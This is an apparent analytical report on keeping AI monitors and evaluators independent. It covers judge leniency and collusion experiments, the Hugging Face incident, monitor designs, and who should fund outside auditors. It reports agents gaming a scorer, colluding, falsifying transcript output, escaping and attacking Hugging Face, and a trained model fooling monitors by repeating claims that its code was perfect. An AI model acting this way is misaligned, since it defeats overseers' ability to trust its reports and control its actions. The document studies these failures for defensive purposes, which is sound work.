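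The paper calls the result for wider release a paradox, because a judge should be stricter when millions of people will use the model. Yet a judge that favoured the model would be lenient in that case too, since release is a reward. The experiment therefore can't distinguish favouritism from a general tendency to be more lenient when told that the verdict matters. The neutral instructions also contained no extra passage, so adding even irrelevant context might have had some effect.

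A keyword search of 4,560 judgements found no mention of the stakes in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. If that is right, reading a judge's chain of thought would not reveal this bias. But it is doubtful that the search worked properly, because the keywords included ordinary words such as "production" and "consequence", which one would expect to appear occasionally in reasoning about drugs or weapons.

AI evaluators can also be lenient when nothing is at stake. In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026), five models scored their own and one another's assessments of how risky merchants were. Their scores averaged 0.46 points higher than those of 26 payments-industry experts.

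### Collusion, leniency or role-play?

General leniency can't fully explain the results of the peer experiments. The models protected trusted peers more than distrusted ones, even though both had done equally bad work and faced the same shutdown. A judge that was only lenient would have treated them alike. Leniency, or a reluctance to shut anything down, could still explain why the models protected distrusted peers at all.

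Role-play is much harder to rule out. A model acting out a story about colleagues would also be kinder to a trusted one and write loyal thoughts on its scratch pad. Role-play could also explain the replication's findings on Kimi K2.5. In 99 per cent of the transcripts where the model broke the rules to save a peer's files, it noticed the conflict and justified its choice. GPT-4.1-mini sorted the transcripts, so this figure also depends on an AI judge. The reasoning shows that the model knew what it was doing within the scenario, but not whether it believed the scenario was real.

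A model that knowingly gives a false grade to save a peer is colluding in the broad sense, even if it acts out of sympathy and the peer doesn't know. Researchers have observed this kind of collusion in staged tests. The bargains that Tirole and Yudkowsky describe are different because they need two parties. The peer in these experiments was only a description in a file and could neither make an offer nor return a favour. Some researchers have also had models monitor copies of themselves, but they often instructed the models to collude, which tests whether models can collude, not whether they would choose to.

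None of these experiments found a deployed monitor covering for an agent. Companies publish so little about what their monitors miss that the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that this doesn't happen.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents cooperated on a large scale outside a staged scenario, but they were being tested rather than evaluating other systems. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which agents try to break into software through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. Some tasks were accidentally impossible. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and many looked for ways to cheat.

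Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research went to OpenAI's offices to investigate the behaviour of AI agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents worked out within hours how to generate proof of having done their task without doing it. But they believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained the proof improperly, so groups of agents tried to swap the target software for an easier version, alter their own records or interfere with the grading.

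About 700 agents went on to attack the company Hugging Face. The investigators concluded that the attack was "primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", and less by a wish to steal the answers. As far as they know, OpenAI had never implemented the check that the agents feared, so the agents could have submitted their false proof and passed. Uncertainty about the scorer seems to have discouraged the agents from simply submitting the proof, but it also gave them a reason to attack Hugging Face to find out how the scorer worked.

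The agents also made sacrifices for one another. Some ended their own runs early, at the risk of failing, so that the group could learn how the scorer responded. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), most of the activity came from a single internal model, and roughly 5 per cent came from GPT-5.6 Sol. This behaviour makes it more plausible that copies of one model could cooperate without being rewarded for it. But these agents shared a problem that a general method of cheating would have helped them all solve, whereas a monitor that reads their transcripts does not have that problem.

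The incident is not an example of a monitor colluding, because the scorer was the target and the investigators do not report that it helped the agents. They also did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, so their findings do not show whether any monitor noticed the agents or how it responded. Their evidence is also limited because they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse the roughly 1,300 very long transcripts they had.

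The tampering with records may be the most worrying part for anyone who relies on monitors. The agents found a way to make a transcript show one command while they ran another, and more than 7 per cent of the transcripts contained output falsified in this way. The falsifications the investigators saw were small tests and easy to notice. Greenblatt adds that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, and that he saw no sign in the transcripts he read that they had managed to rewrite the original records. If agents learned to do this well, an honest monitor would be in the same position as the Soviet statistical office, which added up whatever the enterprises chose to report.

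## Which technical designs keep a monitor independent?

Even an honest monitor needs an accurate record of what the agent did. OpenAI's guidelines of 29 September 2026 recommend keeping agents' transcripts in write-once storage, which nobody can edit later, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. This would stop an agent from editing its transcript later, but not from producing a false one, as agents did in the Hugging Face incident. The record would be harder to fake if a separate machine ran the agent's commands and logged them. A company would still have to make sure that the monitor judges the record fairly.

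### Hiding what makes a monitor lenient

A company can avoid most self-attribution bias by having a model review the work in a new conversation. The reviewer gets the finished work and the user's original request, but none of the agent's earlier steps. In the experiments by Khullar and colleagues, GPT-5 made far fewer mistakes when it reviewed its patches this way than when it wrote and rated them in a single reply.

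Rereading everything takes computing time. The reviewer may also misjudge a step whose purpose was obvious from the earlier conversation. The company could give the reviewer the agent's explanation, but a persuasive explanation might make the reviewer lenient again. If the same model does the review, it still has the same blind spots.

Hiding the author's name is easier but seems to achieve less. Ansari and colleagues' judges overrated their own answers even without seeing names. Chae and colleagues found that labels can raise ratings slightly, so removing them is worthwhile, but a monitor can still recognize a model by its style. Another model could rewrite the work in a neutral style, but the rewrite might add or remove a flaw, and the monitor would no longer be reviewing what the agent submitted.

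The instructions should also leave out the consequences of the verdict, since the judges tested by Gupta and colleagues flagged fewer harmful responses when told about them. A company can go further by having the monitor report only facts, such as whether the agent deleted files that the user had not mentioned, and using a fixed rule to decide whether to stop the agent. The monitor still needs to be told where the code will run, because a missing password check is more serious in a bank than in a game. A capable model may guess that a bad report has consequences even if nobody mentions them.

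### Checks that don't use an AI model

None of this helps if the monitor mistakes flawed code for correct code. Ghanem lists six things that a builder and its checker can share, any of which can cause both to make the same errors. The table gives an example of each for a coding agent and its monitor.

| What they share | Example | Does another vendor help? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Both learned from the same public code | Usually not |
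| Model lineage | Both descend from one base model | Partly |
| Training procedure | Both had the same safety training | Yes |
| Tools and context | Both use the same instructions and search results | No |
| Method of checking | Both rely on patterns learned from data | No |
| Standard of comparison | Both follow the same faulty specification | No |

A different kind of check, such as a test or a program analyser, can address some of the overlaps between monitor and agent that remain after switching vendors. Suppose an agent writes code that refunds an online shop's customers. A test runs the code on a case with a known answer, such as a £30 order with £10 already refunded, and checks that it pays out no more than £20. A program analyser searches the code for known kinds of fault, such as text from a web form reaching the database unchecked.

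A formal proof that code has a certain property covers every possible input. Someone first states the property in mathematical terms, for instance that total refunds never exceed the price of an order. A small program then checks each step of the proof. An AI model can write the proof, because the checker rejects any invalid step no matter who wrote it.

Good evidence shows that such tools catch mistakes that AI models share. Ghanem cites a formal analysis of about 331,000 programs written by nine models, which found that at least 62 per cent were vulnerable and that the models made broadly the same errors. The study of students who looked for faults in railway software also shows the value of a different method, since the students who tested the software caught many faults that those who read it missed.

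These tools can miss faults. An analyser finds only the kinds of fault that its makers anticipated, and a test can pass faulty code if its expected answer is wrong. In the missile-interceptor experiment, many agents calculated the wrong circle. If they had also written the tests, they would probably have used the same circle to calculate the expected answers, and the faulty code would have passed.

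A proof also depends on its specification. Ghanem's example is seL4, the core of an operating system. Its designers proved that it meets its specification, but they had to make assumptions about the hardware and other software. If the shop's specification doesn't say that customers may refund only their own orders, code that lets anyone refund anyone's order could pass every test and be proved to meet the specification. Ghanem argues that only the people responsible for the requirements can decide what the specification should say.

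Real outcomes can expose a bad specification. If a shop is losing money, its bank balance will fall even if the specification is met. OpenAI found some failures of a long-running model through limited internal use, after its evaluations had missed them. It paused access and built new evaluations from what it had seen. But the harm has already happened by the time a bad outcome appears, so this check works best when a company can release a change to a few users first and undo it quickly.

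### Planted flaws and random samples

A separate team can test what a monitor misses in ordinary use by adding a flaw to correct work and submitting it through the usual channel. The team records whether the monitor catches the flaw, then withdraws the work before release. These tests give the company a miss rate for each kind of flaw, which it can track as its models change.

When flaws are planted, evaluators know how many there are and can calculate what share a system finds. Ghanem reports that in a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, AI systems found 54 of 63 planted vulnerabilities, or 86 per cent. They also found 18 previously unknown real vulnerabilities. Those discoveries may be more useful, but they don't give a success rate, because nobody knows how many real vulnerabilities the systems missed.

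Past incidents can serve the same purpose. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face incident through its new monitoring system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Passing this test is a useful minimum standard, but OpenAI had expanded the system after the incident and knew what it had to catch. An escape in September is better evidence because nobody had staged it. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

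Planted flaws also keep human reviewers alert. Ghanem cites research in which even experts stopped checking a machine that was nearly always right, and became vigilant again when its reliability varied. A reviewer who never overrules a monitor known to make mistakes probably isn't checking its verdicts.

Planting good flaws takes skill, and the flaws can cover only the problems that the team thinks of. Reviewing a random sample of the work that the monitor has passed can reveal other problems. OpenAI does something similar in the first stage of its monitoring, which uses simple classifiers called probes to read a model's internal activity. An AI reviewer checks a random 5 per cent of the activity that the probes don't flag, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. OpenAI's largest training runs and internal coding work skip the probes and go straight to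 the reviewer.

A 5 per cent sample is good at finding common failures but not rare ones. If the probes miss 60 similar incidents, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one will be in the sample. If they miss only one, the chance is 5 per cent. The reviewer may also miss the same kinds of incident as the probes, so people need to read some of the sample themselves.

OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

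### Making collusion harder

In Gujarat, random assignment stopped factories from choosing lenient auditors. A company can do the same by picking a monitor at random from a pool only after the agent has submitted its work. If two of the five monitors in the pool would cover for the agent, the agent has a 40 per cent chance of getting one of them. If the company picks two different monitors and either can raise the alarm, the chance that both cover for the agent falls to 10 per cent.

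This adds little work beyond the second review and maintaining several monitors. But it depends on the monitors behaving differently, so a pool of five copies of one model gives almost no protection.

Separate memory makes it harder for an agent and a monitor to collude. The monitor starts each review without notes from earlier ones and can't write anywhere the agent can read. OpenAI's incident reports show why this is sensible. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*, one model left itself instructions to invent missing financial data and hide this from the user, and instructions to hide mistakes were often followed. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* reported that in other cases, models used websites and software repositories to share information.

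A company therefore has to test whether its barriers work. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI describes having teams of its strongest models try to communicate with agents from which they should be isolated. However, the transcript is a channel that the company can't close, because the monitor has to read what the agent wrote. Barriers also don't stop copies of one model from predicting each other's behavior without exchanging messages.

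A monitor without memory may also miss harm that builds up over many sessions, such as an agent copying a few customer records each day. The company could give the monitor a history that neither system can edit, although a longer history gives the agent more space to leave messages.

The company can also reward a monitor for reporting, provided that someone verifies the reports. Without verification, the monitor will learn to flag everything. Suppose the monitor gains one point in training for a confirmed flaw and loses a quarter of a point for a false alarm. Flagging gains points on average whenever the chance of a flaw is above 20 per cent. If a false alarm loses a full point, the monitor should flag only when a flaw is more likely than not. Under either scheme, the company also has to check some of the work that the monitor passed and penalise the monitor for the flaws it missed.

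The evidence for random assignment and accuracy rewards comes mainly from human auditors, and the Gujarat experiment tested the two together. A reward for accuracy may also fail to motivate a model that has other goals. The reward also depends on how well reviewers can verify the monitor's work, because reviewers who share its blind spots will miss the same flaws and reward it as if it were accurate.

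### Why people still have to check some of the work

Comparing AI judges with one another can't reveal a mistake they all make. Even research on the weaknesses of AI judges can have this problem. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) argues for fixed checks alongside AI judges, but people scored only 15 of its 54 code-quality cases, and a model calibrated to match those people labelled the other 39. The paper acknowledges this weakness and says that all its agents and judges came from one model family.

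A company might try to use a few human labels to correct a large number of AI verdicts. Suppose a judge passes 93 per cent of a model's answers. People check a random sample of those answers and pass 3 percentage points fewer of them than the judge does. The company subtracts 3 points and estimates that 90 per cent of the answers are right. This removes the judge's bias on average, but the correction is uncertain because the sample is small.

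Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, such methods can at best halve the number of human labels needed for a given precision, even with an unlimited number of AI verdicts.

For example, suppose a model is right 90 per cent of the time. If people check 1,000 randomly chosen answers, their estimate of its accuracy will usually be within about 2 percentage points of the truth. Suppose an AI judge's verdicts are also right 90 per cent of the time. In every 1,000 answers, the model gets 100 wrong and the judge makes 100 mistakes. If the judge passes 50 bad answers and rejects 50 good ones, people still have to check about 800 answers for the same precision. In the best case, the judge catches all 100 bad answers and rejects 100 good ones, and people have to check about 560.

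The saving is limited because a judge that makes at least as many mistakes as the model must be wrong in at least half of its rejections. A rejection is therefore weak evidence that the model made a mistake.

The proof assumes that each answer is either right or wrong and that people check a random sample. It also assumes that the final estimate is correct on average, and that the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the model. For judges that give probabilities instead of a yes or no, Dorner and colleagues proved the limit only for the standard method of correction. More accurate judges can save more labour. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the minimum falls from half of the labels to a quarter. This could happen when checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

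In practice, the savings were often smaller than the limit. Dorner and colleagues tested yes-or-no verdicts on an exam and a chatbot test, and found that only the best judges assessing a much weaker model could save more than half the labels. The models they tested date from 2024 or earlier, but the proof doesn't depend on which models are used.

If nobody corrects its verdicts, a weak judge can even rank models in reverse order of accuracy. Suppose several models answer yes-or-no questions, and each is right on every question the judge gets right and on some others. Each additional correct answer differs from the judge's answer, so the most accurate model gets the lowest score.

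The limit can apply even when a monitor is more capable than the agent, because serious misbehaviour is rare. Suppose an agent behaves properly in 99.9 per cent of 100,000 transcripts, and its monitor judges 99 per cent of the transcripts correctly, flagging all 100 bad ones but also 1,000 good ones. If people read transcripts at random to estimate how often the agent misbehaves, using the monitor's verdicts reduces the number they have to read by only about 9 per cent.

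Random reading is a poor way to find the bad transcripts. People could find them all by reading the 1,100 flagged ones, but they wouldn't know that they had unless they also read some that the monitor had passed. If they read 3,000 of those and found nothing wrong, they could be only 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 was bad. Reading that many would take more than a year at the rate of 50 transcripts a week that Anthropic reported in April.

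*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds the judge's error rates into the estimate and allows them to differ between kinds of output. But establishing those rates again requires some reliable answers from a source other than the judge.

### What training does to a monitor

A monitor can lose its independence if the company uses it to train the agent. In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. If the score includes a penalty for looking suspicious to the monitor, the agent can raise its score by behaving honestly or by cheating in ways the monitor doesn't notice.

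Suppose an agent cheats on 100 tasks, crudely on 90 and subtly on 10. The monitor misses 9 of the crude cheats and 8 of the subtle ones, or 17 per cent overall. Training then eliminates the crude cheats, but the subtle ones usually go unpunished, so the agent learns to use them more often and they increase to 50. The unchanged monitor still misses four-fifths of these, so 40 cheats now escape instead of 17.

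A company could keep a second monitor out of training and use it only to test the finished model. Researchers examined this idea in July 2026 by training Qwen3-8B, a small model, on programming tasks. The model could cheat by writing in the answer that a visible test expected. It was rewarded for passing the test and penalized according to how suspicious one monitor rated its work. The researchers also tracked how well other monitors, not used in training, could tell cheating from honest work.

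Training the model against a probe also made all the language-model monitors less accurate, and training it against a weaker language model, Claude 3 Haiku, made the probes less accurate. But training it against a stronger monitor from DeepSeek seemed to make most of the other monitors more accurate, and the model rarely fooled the DeepSeek monitor.

In one run, the model learned to repeat hundreds of times that its code was perfect. The weaker monitors then missed the cheating entirely. The stronger ones still rated the cheating as suspicious, but they began to rate honest code as suspicious too, because it contained the same claims. The share of pairs in which one of them correctly ranked a cheating solution as more suspicious than an honest one fell from 99.6 per cent to 81 per cent.

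A monitor can also start missing cheats even though it still scores them as more suspicious than honest work. Suppose it used to give cheats a suspicion score of 9 and honest work a 1, with an alarm at 5. After training, cheats score 4 and honest work scores 0. The monitor now misses every cheat, but an alarm set at 2 would catch them all. To know where to set the alarm, the company needs examples of cheating that it identified without using the monitor.

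These experiments used one small model and one kind of task, and many of the estimates were imprecise. They show that keeping a monitor out of training doesn't guarantee its independence, but they aren't enough to predict which monitors will get worse. A company can also undo the separation by accident. If it discards every model that the second monitor flags and keeps training new ones until one passes, it may select a model that fools that monitor.

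The same concern applies to an agent's chain of thought, which is most useful to a monitor when the agent has no reason to disguise it. OpenAI's September guidelines therefore recommend hiding the chain of thought from automated graders during reinforcement learning. However, a developer who follows this advice can't directly penalise bad intentions that appear there.

This rule is easy to break by accident. OpenAI disclosed that graders had seen the chain of thought during part of the training for several models, including GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear sign that this had made the models harder to monitor, but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with the analysis and noted that Anthropic had made the same mistake. Graders saw the chain of thought in 8 per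 cent of the training episodes for models including Mythos and Opus 4.6, which were the agent and the monitor in Anthropic's April pipeline.

### One design for AI-written code

The online shop could combine several of these methods when an agent changes its refund code.

1. Before the agent starts, the person responsible for refunds writes the rules and a set of tests that the agent never sees. This gives the tests some statistical independence from the agent's misunderstandings, provided that the person doesn't get them from the same AI model.
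2. When the agent submits its code, a program stores the original in write-once storage. It then prepares a copy for review without the agent's name, its praise of its own work or any mention of what the verdict will decide. This protects incentive independence by giving the monitor less reason to favour the agent.
3. Other programs run the hidden tests and analyse the code in a sealed environment. They have incentive independence because they have no goals, and statistical independence for the faults that they cover.
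4. The shop randomly selects a monitor from several model families, having already measured how often each one misses the agent's flaws. The monitor works in a new conversation without memory of earlier reviews. The different family and new conversation improve statistical independence, while random selection and separate memory protect incentive independence by making a deal harder.
5. If the code affects logins, encryption or permissions, a person must approve it. Other changes go to a small share of customers, and the shop reverses them automatically if refunds don't match the bank's records. The bank's records are statistically independent of the agent because its misunderstandings don't affect them.
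6. People check a random 10 per cent of the changes that have passed. They record their own view before they see the monitor's verdict, which protects their statistical independence from the monitor.

Ghanem recommends human approval for the sensitive code in step 5, but expects that people who have to approve a very large number of changes will start approving them without checking properly. Ghanem hypothesizes that carefully checking a sample might then catch more flaws than hurriedly checking everything. There is better evidence for having people form their own view before they see a machine's answer, since Ghanem cites research in which this made them less likely to rely too heavily on that answer.

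Suppose the agent submits 1,000 routine changes, of which 100 are flawed. The tests and analysers stop 60 of the flawed changes, and the monitor stops 24 of the remaining 40. If there are no false alarms, 916 changes pass, including 16 with flaws. A 10 per cent sample of those 916 contains about 92 changes, of which fewer than two are flawed on average. The sample has almost a one in five chance of containing no flawed changes.

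The sample therefore catches few of the flaws that get through, and is mainly useful for estimating how many there are. After five such batches, it should contain about eight flawed changes, enough for a rough estimate if the reviewers recognise them. Planted flaws would give a faster warning if the monitor got worse at catching a known kind of mistake.

None of these steps provides organisational independence, because the shop runs the agent, chooses the monitors and employs the people who check the sample. A manager who wanted to report a lower error rate could shrink the sample or remove the monitor that raises the most alarms.

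## Who should choose and pay the evaluators of AI systems?

An outside auditor might notice that the shop's manager had shrunk the sample, but a manager who chooses and pays the auditor can look for a lenient one, as factories could in Gujarat. Engineers wrote rules against this for critical software long before AI models did any checking. Standard 1012 from the engineers' association IEEE (2025) calls for three kinds of independence.

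Verifiers are technically independent if they did not build the system and they form their own understanding of the problem. They are managerially independent if a separate organisation decides what to examine and reports the findings without needing the developer's approval. They are financially independent if the developer does not control their budget. Some institutions require independent verification without requiring all three kinds of independence. Virginia Tech's *Independent Verification & Validation (IV&V)* requires an outside verifier for very high-risk computing projects but charges the cost to the organisation developing them. The check can still be reliable if the developer can't withhold payment after a bad report.

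### Outside auditors with the same blind spots

Suppose an auditing firm meets all three conditions. Its staff have never worked for the developer, they choose what to examine, and a public fund pays them. The developer gives them thousands of long transcripts, too many to read in the time available, so they have an AI model read most of them. If that model comes from the developer, or was trained on similar data, it may overlook the same problems as the developer's own monitor. The firm would still meet the standard, which is the weakness Ghanem identified.

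The three investigators of the Hugging Face incident already depended on AI models in this way. They had six days at OpenAI, and even if they had split the roughly 1,300 transcripts between them, each would have had to read about 72 a day. They used AI agents instead. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

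More access makes this dependence worse because auditors have more material to read. They therefore need to check their own tools with planted flaws and random samples, just as a company needs to check its monitors.

### Developers that rate themselves

Developers do most of the evaluation of their own systems. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research its models do, and reported that Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic chose the measure, paid for the evaluation, controlled the data and decided what to publish. It also used Claude models to rate how much Claude had contributed.

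It isn't obvious whether Anthropic would want this number to be too high or too low, since a high figure might impress investors but alarm regulators. The raters' possible bias is a clearer concern, because a Claude model may overrate work by Claude models. If that bias was the same in both months, it would not explain the growth, just as Soviet growth rates would have stayed accurate if the cheating had been equal each year. The rise is therefore more believable than the exact level, provided that the raters and instructions did not change between the two months.

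Outsiders have reviewed some of Anthropic's claims about automation, but they see only part of the evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined a chapter of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. The chapter relied heavily on unpublished material, including internal tests, monitoring for signs of faster research and a survey of how staff used the models. METR had seen some of this material through other work with the company, but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. Still, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methodology of an Anthropic risk report while agreeing that the risk was low.

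### What evaluators pay for access

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model can also do harm while only the company's staff are using it, and many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. Apollo evaluates AI systems for deceptive behaviour and wants to do this work inside AI companies, so it benefits from the argument. But the argument seems right, since nobody can check a company's monitors by testing a finished model from outside.

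An evaluator who needs inside access depends on the developer's goodwill. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes how this affected the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI and the investigators first planned a two-day visit, which grew to six days over three visits. The investigators received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. OpenAI redacted confidential information from their report, and the investigators changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's comments. They said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, and they praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them.

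They also acknowledged that they had not wanted to deter developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents, and that this affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. Their motive was public-spirited, but even without payment it gave them the same reason to be lenient as an auditor who hopes to be rehired. Nonprofit evaluators can therefore lack incentive independence even when they fund their own work.

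Comments on a draft can weaken a report even when the evaluator has nothing to gain. Strange Loop Canon's *Who Audits the Auditors?* tested an AI auditor on 150 decisions that another AI system had made without quite enough evidence. In the 25 cases where the audited system could not reply, the auditor never wrongly approved the decision. When the system could reply, the auditor dropped a correct objection without new evidence in 12 per cent of cases. A reminder to stay independent cut this to 4 per cent. The difference between the cases with and without replies is suggestive but not conclusive, because an auditor with a true error rate of 12 per cent would still make no errors in 25 cases about 4 per cent of the time.

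The experiment suggests a rule that human evaluators could use too. A developer may correct facts in a draft, but the evaluator should withdraw an objection only in response to new evidence or a stated flaw in the original reasoning. If the evaluator published the first verdict and the reason for any change, readers could check whether the evaluator had followed the rule.

### The promises of September 2026 and what followed

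In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly the same access as an employee. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. According to Reuters, the accord includes independent evaluation among its four safety measures but does not specify how to carry it out. It also has no means of enforcement, according to TVN24's *Apel w sprawie AI. Pionierzy chcą nowego organu*.

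The companies therefore negotiated the terms with each evaluator. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it sought only the right to redact confidential information, not approval over the full text of reports.

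Ten days later, Anthropic announced an arrangement with three levels of access. The table compares it with the terms Apollo accepted at OpenAI in November.

| Evaluator | What it can see | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio at Anthropic (lowest level) | Material for a narrow review | Anthropic must approve |
| Middle-level evaluators at Anthropic | More information | The evaluator, subject to redactions that it can challenge in public |
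| METR at Anthropic (highest level) | About as much as Anthropic's risk staff | METR, subject to narrow redactions that it can challenge in public |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Agreed models, periods and questions | Apollo, but OpenAI can redact evidence |

METR has the strongest position of these evaluators. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have Anthropic computers and office space, and Anthropic cannot veto their findings. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic also chose METR itself, and no law requires it to keep METR on.

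Evaluators at the lower levels have a reason to please the company. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights afterwards. A company can reasonably give more access to people who have proved careful with its secrets, but SecureBio can't be sure that a harsh review would count in its favour. Anthropic could remove this doubt by promising to move SecureBio to a higher level if it meets security rules, whatever its review concludes.

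Paying an evaluator creates a more familiar conflict of interest. Anthropic directly pays its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, which is the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. Anthropic and Accenture have had a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

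On the day of the announcement, a group of evaluating organisations published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Under its conditions, an evaluator should have no other significant business with the developer, and no payment should depend on its findings. Accenture seems to fail the first condition. It is so large that the evaluation fee alone may not sway it, but its joint business with Anthropic probably does better when customers trust Claude. Anthropic's own criteria, published in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), also rule out evaluators that own shares in the company or depend on it financially. Anthropic concedes that the money ought to come from a shared pool or a government, but says that neither source exists yet.

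On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that its evaluators would be METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo may talk only to staff whom OpenAI selects, although it can suggest names. It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. That disclosure would let readers see where evidence is missing, though they couldn't tell how bad that evidence is.

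Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the scheme and considers the evaluators credible, but argues that the scheme falls short of Altman's promise. Goodfire's role looks to him like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mother Jones is more critical, arguing that a truly independent inquiry would not give OpenAI the final say on so much. Mother Jones's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, so its tone warrants some caution, but OpenAI itself acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed.

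The scheme does address a gap in public knowledge about AI monitors. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including any that the company's monitors may have missed. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to let METR test the monitors themselves. Apollo will examine whether a model's reasoning would reveal an attempt to undermine its safeguards. If the evaluators publish how often the monitors miss misbehaviour, outsiders will no longer have to rely only on the developer's account of how well its monitors work.

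### Developers, a shared pool or the state

The easiest arrangement to set up is for developers to pay evaluators directly. The company can choose specialists who understand its systems, agree on security rules and let them start within weeks. But it can also end the contract, demand a narrower scope or choose someone more agreeable next time. A rule against payments that depend on the findings would stop only the crudest form of pressure, because evaluators would still have an incentive to please the company so that it hires them again.

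Developers could fund evaluations without choosing the evaluators if they paid a compulsory fee into a shared pool. An outside body would use the pool to pay evaluators fixed fees, and would assign them at random for fixed terms. A second evaluator could then repeat a random part of each assessment. A similar scheme led pollution auditors in Gujarat to report more truthfully, but nobody has tested one on evaluators of AI systems.

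There may be too few qualified evaluators for the lottery to work as well as it did there. The AI Evaluator Forum has only twelve member organisations, and they have different specialities. Suppose three of them can assess whether a model is hiding its aims. With a random draw each year, a developer would get each of the three once every three years on average, so they would still have some reason to stay on good terms with it. Frequent changes would also waste the months that evaluators spend learning how a company works. Longer terms would reduce that waste but give more time for friendships to form.

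Evaluators in the pool would also need a right of access, because an AI developer today can refuse to share its records, whereas a factory can't easily turn away an auditor its regulator has assigned. If the developers ran the pool, they could jointly favour lenient evaluators, so someone else would have to control the list and the fees.

A public evaluator could have both a budget and a legal right to see the evidence. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint experts who are independent of AI companies. It can demand access to the model and fine a company that refuses. Its enforcement powers over these models began in August 2026, but they are meant for investigations and do not place permanent inspectors inside companies. A lawsuit can also force a company to hand over documents, but usually only after the harm has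 happened. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what the state's attorney general called a loss of control in 80 incidents.

Less intrusive laws may achieve little. A public registry of AI auditors, as in California's AB 1405, could show people who the auditors are, but official approval did not keep Gujarat's auditors honest while the factories paid them.

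Governments have interests of their own. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body, so it does not need a developer's money, but it depended on American companies for early access to their models. According to TVN24, the US government blocked that access until about a month after the White House accord. Public evaluators may also be pressured to protect a national industry, and a government that wants good news can dismiss them. They would therefore need fixed terms and published methods, as a statistics office does.

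Finding evaluators with enough expertise is also difficult. Anthropic (2023) argued that at least some auditors need deep experience of machine learning and that they must be able to protect valuable secrets. A public body has to compete for such people with the companies it inspects. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators station in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replies in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that bank inspection teams are larger, rotate their staff and have decades of practice. He expects METR's six researchers to spend most of their time keeping up with Anthropic's documents.

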